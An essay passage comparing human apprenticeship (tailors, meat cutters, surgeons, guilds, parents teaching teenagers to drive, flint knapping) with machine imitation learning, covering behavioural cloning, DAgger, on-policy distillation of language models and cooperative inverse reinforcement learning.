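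Carole Cain, whose research Lave and Wenger draw on, found that the members do this without formal instruction and usually without correcting anybody outright. After a newcomer speaks, later speakers pick up the parts that fit the organisation's view of alcoholism, add similar episodes from their own lives, and pass over the rest. This is correction in a broad sense, because experienced members are responding to what the learner said, but the newcomer has to notice which parts got no response. A member eventually visits someone who is still drinking and tries to persuade them to join, and other members then recognise the visitor as an old-timer.

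### Apprentices who could not see the work

Lave and Wenger's last case, meat cutters in American supermarkets, comes from a study by Hannah Meara Marshall published in 1972. The apprentices were legitimate participants in the trade, enrolled in a union programme that combined classes with work in a store and led to a skilled worker's pay and status after two and a half years. Much of the teaching was out of date. Apprentices learned to make wholesale cuts that the stores did not use, and to sharpen knives although a company regularly delivered sharp ones.

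The stores could have made up for this, but they put selling meat first. To get the most work from their staff, department managers gave each skilled butcher short, repetitive tasks and left apprentices at the wrapping machine. An apprentice could wrap meat for years if no newer one arrived to take over. In some stores the machine was in a different room from the cutting, so apprentices could not watch the butchers work. One apprentice, told to take some badly arranged trays back to the butchers, was scared to go into the cutting room because everyone there knew so much about meat. Apprentices in poor neighbourhoods had more chances to practise cutting than those in wealthy ones, probably because a spoiled piece of meat cost the store less.

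The sociologist Howard Becker argued that teaching is scarce in most apprenticeships and that apprentices have to seek it out themselves. Lave disagrees, arguing that everyday work gives newcomers a broad view of what they are to learn, and that they can learn a good deal from it and from fellow learners without being taught. Her answer fits the tailors and the midwives, who could see the whole job from the start. It does not help an apprentice whom a wall keeps from seeing the work, and Lave herself uses the butchers to show how the organisation of work can cut learners off.

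Someone who gets no useful teaching may still learn by watching the work. Brown and Duguid take their title from a remark by the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore about a great musician who stayed in his family's house. The musician was determined to teach Tagore music, "and consequently no learning took place". Tagore still picked up some "stolen knowledge" by watching and listening when the musician played for pleasure or for guests. Brown and Duguid conclude that learners need to see the real practice, because instructors can put relatively little of it into words. A gifted poet's memory of one bad teacher is weak evidence about teaching in general, but it fits the quartermasters' complaint about specialist schools.

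*Making Apprenticeship Training Visible*, by the anthropologist Prentice (2022), describes senior surgeons who place a hand over a trainee's to guide the knife. They also judge whether trainees show common sense, fit into the group and know when to ask a question and when to stay silent. During rounds, trainees might criticise a peer who had come in unshaven, sometimes with jokes or derision. Trainees learn how a surgeon ought to behave, and colleagues hold them to it even in matters that have little to do with operating skill.

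Close supervision and other parts of an apprenticeship can be unpleasant. Lave and Wenger mention construction workers on high steel frames who hazed apprentices so roughly that it interfered with learning. Prentice discusses research by another anthropologist, Wong, on surgeons in China. These surgeons spend long periods as trainees because senior surgeons mistrust newcomers' earlier training, and they must also publish in prestigious journals. Wong calls this a "cruel apprenticeship". Lave writes that apprenticeship in Europe and America has a "deservedly ugly reputation" as a way of exploiting children and other newcomers for their labour. She draws on West Africa and Yucatán to argue that learning through apprenticeship doesn't require such exploitation. But people often agree to train apprentices because their labour is cheap, and there is always a temptation to take the labour and skip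 the training.

### Indentures, guilds and masterpieces

Historically, apprenticeship in Europe put this exchange into a contract. Prentice quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines an apprentice as a learner bound by legal agreement to serve an employer for a certain number of years, with the employer bound in return to instruct them. In England the contract was an *indenture*. A clerk wrote it out twice on one sheet and cut the copies apart along a wavy or toothed line, so that each side could prove its copy genuine by fitting it against the other. The master typically promised to teach the trade and provide food and lodging. The apprentice promised to obey, to keep the master's secrets, and not to marry, gamble or haunt taverns. From 1563 English law required seven years of apprenticeship before a person could practise many trades.

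Little in these promises concerns technique. The historian James Farr, whom Prentice quotes, describes early modern apprenticeship as moral and political socialisation as much as initiation into the trade. The political side was clear in London, where someone who completed an apprenticeship could become "free" of a company, as the city's guilds were called, and through it a citizen. A freeman could open a shop, take on apprentices and help run the city.

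Many guilds on the European continent also required a *masterpiece*. After an apprenticeship and some years of paid work for other masters, the candidate made a demanding object to the guild's specifications, such as a lock or a cabinet, and established masters judged it. These judges were also the candidate's future competitors, unlike the person who picks a policy for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Their verdict therefore reflected whom they wanted to admit as well as the candidate's skill. Some guilds set expensive tasks for outsiders and eased the requirements for masters' sons, and many barred women and Jews.

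In practice, many apprentices did not serve the full term in their contracts. In London in the 1690s, large numbers left early. So many departures would have ruined masters who spent the early years only training apprentices and counted on the later years to recover the cost. Apprentices more likely did useful work from early on and learned gradually alongside it, much as in Tailors' Alley.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that long apprenticeships were unnecessary. He thought apprentices had no stake in their work because the master got the benefit of it. Young people would work more attentively, he argued, if masters paid them from the start for the little they could do and made them pay for any materials they spoiled.

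Some apprenticeships outside Europe also end formally. Workshops in Accra, Ghana, have held a "freeing", at which senior guests eat and drink at the apprentice's expense and give speeches full of advice. They may also make the apprentice perform a few slightly humiliating stunts, meant to teach something about how a tradesman should behave.

### A workshop that adults have arranged

If masters often teach so little, it is puzzling that difficult skills survive from one generation to the next. The philosopher Kim Sterelny addresses this puzzle in *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), a book about how humans came to depend on learning from one another. People made sophisticated stone tools long before there were schools. Working out such a skill alone would take far too long, and simply watching an expert would not be enough to master it.

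Sterelny argues that the young learn by doing, in an environment that adults have arranged. Adults leave tools, raw materials, half-finished pieces and good examples of the finished product within reach. They let children come along and give them jobs they can manage. The learner still has to practise and make mistakes, but the surroundings make useful discoveries likely and serious mistakes rare. At first the adults need not intend any of this as teaching. They may want help with the work, or just be unable to keep children away. Deliberate teaching can then develop as an improvement to an arrangement that already works.

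As a description of the distant past, this account is partly conjecture, because lessons leave few traces for archaeologists, but it fits Tailors' Alley well. Apprentices there progressed from buttons to shears, which kept beginners away from costly errors, and they were always surrounded by trousers at every stage of production. The account also suggests that the machine technique has more human help than it seems to. Before the program saw any driving, Abbeel and Ng chose the features that mattered and provided a simulation in which it could practise.

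### Acquiring a skill and joining a group

In 2000, Ng and Russell wrote of "apprenticeship learning to acquire skilled behavior", describing skill as something a learner comes to have. The education researcher Anna Sfard examined this way of talking in *On Two Metaphors for Learning and the Dangers of Choosing Just One* (1998). In the *acquisition metaphor*, knowledge is a kind of possession, and learning means getting it. People use this metaphor when they speak of acquiring concepts, absorbing facts or transferring skills. In the *participation metaphor*, learning means becoming somebody who takes part in an activity with others, so the emphasis is more on what the learner does, and with whom, than on what the learner has.

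Lave firmly favors the participation view, proposing to treat learning as becoming a member of a community and growing skill as part of that process. On this view, the tailors' apprentices learned sewing techniques as part of becoming tailors, rather than collecting them for later use.

Sfard argues that research needs both metaphors. If knowledge is only a possession, it is hard to explain why the same person calculates differently in a shop and in a test. Seeing it only as participation makes it hard to say what people take with them when they leave one group and do well in another. Both problems appear in Lave's own experiments.

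Lave asked tailors to estimate the length of trouser waistbands, then of loops of string, straight pieces of string and pieces of wood, which were progressively less like the objects in their daily work. She predicted that tailoring experience would help most with waistbands and gradually less with the rest, and her preliminary analysis was consistent with this. The gradual decline suggests that the tailors could apply their skill to unfamiliar objects, but only to a limited extent. In later experiments, Lave found that tailors who had been to school used school arithmetic when she tested them, but similar tailors used the shop's methods when she watched them at work. Tailors without schooling used an unusually laborious version of shop arithmetic in her tests and seemed to make up some of it on the spot. The methods tailors used depended on what kind of situation they thought they were in.

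Sfard's distinction is useful for comparing the two kinds of apprenticeship because the 2004 algorithm closely fits her first metaphor, learning as acquisition. The algorithm produces a collection of policies that someone can copy to another computer, and no part of the procedure corresponds to joining a community.

### Rules that the master cannot state

Machine learning can justifiably borrow the word "apprenticeship" because it resembles the kind of learning that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He wrote that an apprentice who watches a master and tries to do likewise unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not explicitly know. An art of this kind passes only from person to person, and can disappear if one generation stops practising it. Polanyi's example was violin making, where scientists with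 microscopes and chemical analysis were still struggling to reproduce the instruments Stradivari had made routinely.

Polanyi used cycling to show how somebody can follow a rule without knowing it. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean θ and a speed v, the sharpness of the curve that balances the fall is

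1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist could say this, and telling it to a beginner would not keep them upright. Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*.

Abbeel and Ng were in the position of Polanyi's master because they could drive but could not write down a reward function for driving. Their program still learned something about the driving that the driver had not stated. This similarity covers the problem they set out to solve.

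Unlike the program, an apprentice tailor can notice something that nobody thought to include in the list of features. If the master always feels the cloth before cutting it, the apprentice may start doing the same and learn the reason years later.

Polanyi added that learning by example means submitting to authority. The apprentice has to follow the master's methods before being able to judge them, and is bound to copy some of the master's bad habits, much as the 2004 algorithm copies its expert's quirks. But human apprentices submit only for a time. Lave points out that a community of practice depends on newcomers to carry on the work and eventually replace the old-timers, which creates tension between them. A tailor who had to sew cuffs the master's way as an apprentice can sew them differently after opening a shop.

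### Eight features of human apprenticeship

The table lists eight features of human apprenticeship and marks which ones the 2004 algorithm has. Few human apprenticeships have all eight in full. For example, the midwives got hardly any deliberate teaching, and some of the meat cutters could not watch the cutting. The table also doesn't show which features a learner needs to become competent. Finding that out requires experiments that add or remove one feature at a time.

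Two of the entries are debatable. The algorithm gets a kind of feedback when it compares its own results with the expert's, but this is not correction, because it does not come from the expert. Whoever records a demonstration may well intend to teach, as the driver in the simulation presumably did, but the algorithm treats the recording the same way regardless.

| Feature | In human apprenticeship | In the 2004 algorithm |
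|---|---|---|
| Observation | The apprentice watches practitioners at work | Yes, through recordings and a fixed list of features |
| Own practice | The apprentice tries the work | Yes, in a simulation |
| Correction | A practitioner responds to what the apprentice has done | No |
| Deliberate teaching | Somebody sets out to help the apprentice learn | No use made of it |
| Real stakes | Mistakes cost the apprentice or other people something | No |
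| Access granted by others | Practitioners decide what the apprentice may see and do | Only in that a designer supplies the recordings and features |
| Membership | Practitioners come to treat the apprentice as one of them | No |
| Power to contest the standard | The apprentice can eventually dispute what counts as good work, and help to change it | No |

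## Can a learner manage without being corrected?

Abbeel and Ng illustrated apprenticeship learning with the example of a young adult learning to drive. Researchers at the University of North Carolina recorded this kind of learning by putting cameras in the cars of 50 families for four months, starting soon after a teenager in each family got a learner's permit. They collected more than 2,000 short clips of the teenagers driving with a parent alongside.

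### What parents say in the car

The UNC Highway Safety Research Center's *Teen driver study* (2014) lists the parents' most common comments: instruction about handling the car (53%), pointing out when it was clear to enter traffic (23%), negative comments about the teenager's driving (22%) and help with navigation (18%). These percentages are almost certainly shares of clips, each of which can contain several kinds of comment. They add up to 116%, which is impossible for shares of all comments, and an earlier report on the same families, the AAA Foundation's *Parents, Teens, and the Learner Stage of Graduated Driver Licensing* (2010), found handling instruction in 54% of clips.

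Parents corrected their children often but rarely explained much. Only 5% of the clips contained "higher-order" instruction, such as how to scan the road or anticipate what other drivers will do. Ehsani (2014) contrasts this with "real-time" instruction, such as "Slow down." Higher-order instruction conveys a principle that also applies elsewhere, for example that a driver has to adjust to rain. Arthur Goodwin, one of the North Carolina researchers, suggests that parents who want a teenager to brake sooner could explain how to look several cars ahead for brake lights. Over the four months, parents gave less instruction about handling the car, but they did not give more higher-order instruction.

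Teenagers learning to drive very rarely crash while a parent is in the car, but their crash rate jumps as soon as they drive alone, according to *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a trial of a training programme for parents. The plan attributes a large share of new drivers' errors to a failure to recognise hazards. Parents may have been doing part of the driving, and the review *Learning to Drive Safely* calls much of what they say "co-driving". When a parent sees a hazard and says "slow down", the teenager slows down, perhaps without finding out what the parent saw.

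The jump probably has other causes too. Teenagers behave differently when no adult is watching, and most of the practice in North Carolina was on routine trips in easy conditions. After a year, nearly half the parents were still uncomfortable letting their child drive alone in at least one condition, such as heavy traffic or rain. The study also had no comparison group of teenagers who only watched their parents drive, which few parents would have agreed to, so it cannot show how much the corrections helped.

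### Stone tools with and without a teacher

Making stone tools is easier to study experimentally. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 people learn to strike sharp flakes off a lump of flint with a hammerstone. Each had a five-minute lesson and then made as many good flakes as possible from one piece of flint. During the lesson, every pupil had a hammerstone and flint to practise with. What the tutor could do depended on which of five conditions the pupil was in:

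- **Reverse engineering:** the pupil saw the tutor's finished flakes but not the tutor.
- **Imitation:** the pupil also watched the tutor make flakes, but the two could not interact.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clear view, and reposition the pupil's hands.
- **Gestural teaching:** tutor and pupil could also use any gestures, but no sounds.
- **Verbal teaching:** they could also talk.

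Each pupil then tutored the next, in chains of up to five or ten people. The table gives estimates for the first pupil in a chain, whose tutor was a trained experimenter.

| Condition | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
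| Gestural teaching | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Watching a tutor was hardly better than looking at finished flakes. The share of usable flakes rose most when tutors could slow down and move the pupil's hands. Speech further improved most of the other results. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too fast for an observer to see details such as the exact point of impact and the angle of the edge.

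The step from imitation to basic teaching comes closest to adding only correction, but it adds other things too. Basic teaching includes repositioning a pupil's hands, which is correction, and slowing down, which only makes the demonstration clearer. The tutors' pay also changed. In the three teaching conditions, it depended partly on how well their pupils did, while in the imitation condition it depended on their own flakes, which was meant to discourage them from teaching. The experiment therefore shows that teaching as a whole helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from correction.

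Five minutes is also very little time to learn a skill that takes years to master. Morgan and colleagues accept that performance in the different conditions might converge in the long run, although they expect the gaps to widen first. The benefits of teaching faded along the chains, and by the fifth pupil performance was similar in all conditions. Pupils who had only just learned made poor tutors. In the verbal condition, they said less than the experimenters had, and less of what they said about making flakes was correct.

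### Why a cloned policy drifts

Researchers can isolate the effect of correction more easily with machines than with people, because they can train the same program with and without it. They have also worked out mathematically why a lack of correction can seriously harm performance.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the situations the expert got into. If the expert always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings don't show how to get back from the verge. A cloned policy that drifts towards the verge is therefore likely to make another mistake and drift further.

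Suppose that the task has T steps, and that in the situations the expert reaches, the policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step t is then at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is wrong as well. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T+1)/2

and this grows with the square of T. At five decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 300 steps. If the policy makes one mistake in a thousand, it could average about 45 wrong steps per drive. A two-minute drive could have 180, four times as many. If a mistake never led to another, the averages would be only 0.3 and 0.6.

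Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound as T²ε, which is about twice as large. In their version, ε is an average over the whole task, and the mistakes may be concentrated at the start, when they can affect the most later steps. They note that the loss does grow this fast in some tasks, though it would be smaller in a task that lets the policy recover by luck.

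### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It is the correction procedure from Gammelli and colleagues' textbook, and it has four steps:

1. The expert does the task, and the program clones the expert's behaviour.
2. The program does the task using its own policy.
3. For each situation the program reached, the expert gives the action the expert would have taken.
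4. The program adds these answers to its data, trains again on all of it, and returns to step 2.

In the simplest version, the program stays in control throughout step 2, even when it drives badly. The expert can instead make some of the decisions in early rounds, because a beginner's worst mistakes lead to situations that a better policy will never reach.

To see why this helps, imagine a drive in which the program takes the first step and the expert takes all the rest. Then let the program take the first two steps, then the first three, until it drives the whole way. Each change gives the program one more decision, in a situation that its own driving has led to. The change matters only if the program disagrees with the expert, which happens with probability ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After T changes,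 the total extra cost is at most

T × ε × u

If the expert can always recover with no more than three bad steps, u is 3. An error rate of one in a thousand then gives at most 0.9 bad steps in the one-minute drive and 1.8 in the two-minute drive, so the maximum grows in proportion to the length of the task.

In this calculation, ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. A cloned policy may make few errors in the situations the expert reached but many more in the ones it gets into itself, so the expert has to show what to do in those situations too. The result also depends on mistakes being repairable. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is about as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

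Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. With plain cloning, adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of how to recover from the program's mistakes. The kart almost never fell after five rounds of training with DAgger, and it never fell after 15.

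Researchers trained programs to play *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The program that learned only from the expert's demonstrations often got Mario stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when right beside one. A program trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but it learned to get out from the expert's answers for those situations.

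### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning's disadvantage compared with correction on long tasks is smaller than these results had suggested. They study cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the program by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is 50%, and 4.6 if p is 1%. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

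Foster and colleagues consider the chance ρ that the program departs from the expert at least once in a run of T steps, rather than counting mistakes step by step. If departing from the expert lowers a run's score by at most T, the expected drop is at most Tρ. They prove that ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that under certain conditions it does not grow with T. A longer task offers more chances to slip, but each demonstration also contains more examples of the right action. The expected drop therefore grows only in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.

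The new result is that, with enough full-length demonstrations, few runs contain any error. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which still holds for a given error rate per step.

The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the program can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that it uses shared parameters throughout instead of learning a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no method using correction can do better than this result in general. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, even for a learner that gets corrections.

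Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that the program did not perform worse when the task was longer. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, longer sequences were harder to imitate. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer sequences.

The programs in these experiments used the same kind of network as their experts, so they could in principle represent the expert exactly. The kart program, however, computed its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a picture of 25 by 19 pixels, which is unlikely to capture everything a human driver does. This may partly explain why correction made such a difference there.

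Foster and colleagues expect correction to help in practice in cases like one they construct, where the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a wrong first move is easy to recover from. A cloned policy has to learn the hard move, whereas a learner that gets corrections can make the wrong move and learn how to recover.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Steering creates another difficulty. Because a steering angle can take any value, a program will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. It therefore departs from the expert at nearly every step, and ρ is no longer a useful measure. The outcome depends instead on whether small deviations stay small. If each step made a deviation 10% larger, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps and almost 14,000 times as large after 100.

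Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this kind of exponential growth can occur even in stable systems, where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the program cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system steady, but its responses would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the system it is in.

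In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues based on this idea, applying no control produced larger errors at first than the learned policies did. But those errors did not accumulate, and both no control and random control ended up doing better than all the learned policies.

The proof covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy with at most simple randomness. This includes inverse reinforcement learning if the program has no further contact with its environment. The proof does not cover Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, because it can practise in a simulation and find out where its own driving leads.

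A program that cannot practise can still limit its errors through *action chunking*, which means committing to a short sequence of actions before looking at the situation again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that fairly short sequences can keep errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. Varied demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. For example, a driver who wanders slightly and steers back shows the program how to recover before it has made any mistakes. Without such help, every method that learns from recordings alone can fail on an unstable system, such as a broom balanced upright on a hand.

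### Correction in language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations is a form of behavioural cloning, because the model learns to predict the next token in texts that people or stronger models wrote. When the model writes its own text, it chooses each token based partly on the tokens it has already produced. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes how an early mistake that the teacher would never make can lead the student further and further from the situations in its training data.

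Developers therefore also train models on feedback about their outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the model writes several answers and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for the first. This is a form of correction because people respond to what the learner has done, but they judge whole answers and need not show where an answer went wrong.

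*On-policy distillation* gives more detailed feedback. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. In the version that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common, the student gets feedback only on the tokens it actually wrote. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) gives the feedback on a token as

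log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the feedback is about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token at that point. If the teacher gives it 80%, the feedback is about +0.5. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) brings the method back to driving.

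*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to DAgger and describes similar limits. Correcting a learner in the situations its own actions lead to helps with long tasks if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can keep its error rate low in those situations. Neither condition is certain to hold for language models.

On-policy distillation often works better than fine-tuning on demonstrations, which is puzzling because cloning can do well in theory. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) offers an explanation based on imperfect teachers. If a student sees only a noisy version of a good expert but tries to perform as well as the expert would without the noise, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. To see roughly why long tasks are hard, suppose a teacher slips on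 1% of steps. Only about one in 150 of its 500-step solutions will contain no slips. Correcting the student's own attempts can avoid the exponential growth, at least when the student knows how the noise works or the clean expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

Researchers have also adapted DAgger for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many turns. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) splits the turns of a software task between student and teacher and trains the student on the teacher's answers. It reports consistent gains for students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on software problems kept out of training. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts the task and an expert model takes over at a random point. The expert's continuation shows how to proceed from a situation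 the student created.

Correcting every token may still not show the student how to recover from a mistake. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such corrections are scattered along a faulty attempt and do not form a complete repair. In its method, the teacher writes longer steps from the situations the student reached. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate by 13.4 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that extending feedback to more of the student's output brought smaller and smaller improvements, possibly because corrections at different points teach much the same thing.

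### Reasons and objections

A master's correction and a DAgger label both respond to the learner's own attempt, so both can deal with mistakes the expert would never make. But the label gives only an action, which makes it real-time instruction in Ehsani's terms. If the label is "brake", the program must work out from many such labels whether the reason was a row of brake lights, rain or a child near the road. A teenager who has been told to look for brake lights several cars ahead can do so on any road.

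Some machine learners get more than the right action. LEAP, for example, could work out the reason for an engineer's override by itself. Foster and colleagues consider an expert who reports how much worse each alternative would be. They construct a case in which this helps enormously, but only if the expert comments on situations the learner has reached. The program can learn from these numbers which mistakes are serious, but not why. Verbal criticism can include reasons, and language models can accept it as text, but in ordinary on-policy distillation the teacher supplies only probabilities.

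The parents in North Carolina seldom gave reasons either, but their children could at least ask for them, or guess them from what they already knew about cars and people.

Human learners can sometimes object to a correction. A teenager learning to drive who is told to slow down can answer that a lorry is close behind, and the parent may withdraw the instruction. Apprentices do not always have this freedom, and surgical trainees have to learn when to stay silent. In DAgger, the expert's answer is correct by definition, and the program cannot dispute it. Methods designed for unreliable teachers can give a doubtful answer less weight, but this does not make the teacher reconsider it.

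The expert may have no indication that it is correcting anyone. In the 2025 method where an expert model takes over partway through a task, the expert receives the record of the earlier steps without being told that a different model took them, and it continues from the student's mistakes as if they were its own.

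## Does it matter whether the expert is trying to teach?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *doing* a task from *showing* somebody how to do it. In its example, a cook making chicken for dinner handles the raw meat, washes their hands and carries on, while a cook teaching a complete beginner also makes sure the beginner notices the washing. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is only doing the task.

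### A game with a shared reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that this assumption rules out many useful ways of teaching. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is an inefficient way to teach it. It would help more to explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and say what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. The robot could also ask questions or try making a cup itself, even if the coffee was undrinkable. Abbeel, who co-invented the 2004 algorithm, was a co-author of this criticism.

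"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes treating the problem of learning what a human wants as a game between the human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, a number or list of numbers describing what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts out knowing only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the situation, choose an action and see what the other did. Because they share a reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by making θ easy to learn, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

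The apprenticeship version of the game has two phases. In the *learning phase* the human and the robot take turns to act, and in the *deployment phase* the robot acts alone. The robot gets no more evidence during deployment, so the best it can do is act on the probability-weighted average of the values of θ that are still possible.

*Demonstration-by-expert* is the assumption that, during the learning phase, the human always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, as if there were no robot to teach. Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to such a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the human could do better than demonstrate like an expert when the robot learns this way.

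### Paperclips and staples

In the worked example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. It watches her make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she simply does her best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and acts on the average, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and a mixed batch 50, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth only 45.9 to her.

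She could instead make one of each, which is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02. An expert would make this choice only if she valued both items equally, so the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51 instead of 46.92. The robot's estimate of 0.5 is slightly wrong, but much closer to the truth than 0.25.

Making one of each pays whenever

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ)

which means whenever θ is at least 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. If the robot knew about the human's new policy it would still respond in the same way, so neither player has a reason to change.

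This proves that in some apprenticeship games an expert who simply performs best is not the best teacher, even for a robot that expects expert performance. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, but in this example it is small. Teaching helps for about 11% of the possible values of θ and raises the total reward by about 0.4% on average across all values.

### A simulated teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which teaching made a clearer difference. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each tied to a point on the grid. The robot inferred the weights using the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

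One demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The other, which they call instructive, chose the trajectory that maximised

w·f − η × ‖f\* − f‖²

where w stands for the true weights, f for the trajectory's feature totals, and f\* for the average totals that the robot would expect from somebody with those weights. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression, and η sets how heavily it counts.

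On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, instructive demonstrations led the robot to learn weights closer to the true ones and to lose less reward when it acted on what it had learned. The differences were statistically significant on every measure (p < 0.0001).

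The instructive demonstrator's program included a model of how the robot drew conclusions, an advantage that a human teacher would lack. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a fairly good but imperfect demonstrator. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different sets of weights predicted the same route, and the demonstrator could not show it which set was right.

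### What people do when asked to show

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will demonstrate for fast learning rather than for reward, but they did not test any people. Ho and colleagues did. They start from a model in which a teacher imagines what an observer would conclude from each possible demonstration, and prefers those that lead to the right conclusion:

probability of showing a demonstration ∝ (probability that the observer infers the true reward from it)^α

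A higher α means a more single-minded teacher. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. Both sets are correct, but a beginner who saw only 2s might think "even" means "two".

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner then did. Some goals could be reached by a direct route that might at first have been heading for a different goal, or by another direct route that made the goal clear from the start. The group showing a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of every three such trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They did so even though reaching the goal would have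 revealed it anyway.

A second experiment, with 58 people, was closer to teaching values. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. An observer would have to apply what they learned from the demonstration to a different grid. Demonstrators who were showing made detours across several safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. They won no fewer points, but showing was easy here because detours across safe tiles carried no penalty.

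Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which was not designed to account for teaching. It still inferred the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. However, they had restricted the program so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from the walking back and forth that people liked the tiles.

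### Eye contact and natural pedagogy

The people in these experiments believed they were teaching another person, and human learners may be unusually good at noticing when someone is trying to teach them. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, propose that human communication is specially adapted for passing on general knowledge, and that infants come prepared to receive it. Adults signal that a message is for the infant by making eye contact, taking turns, or speaking in a high, sing-song voice. According to the theory, these *ostensive* signals make an infant more likely to follow the adult's gaze and to copy parts of an action that make no obvious sense.

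*Social cognition* describes a study in which an adult switched on a light by touching a box with their head. Infants quickly learned to do the same if the adult had made eye contact first, but hardly any did otherwise.

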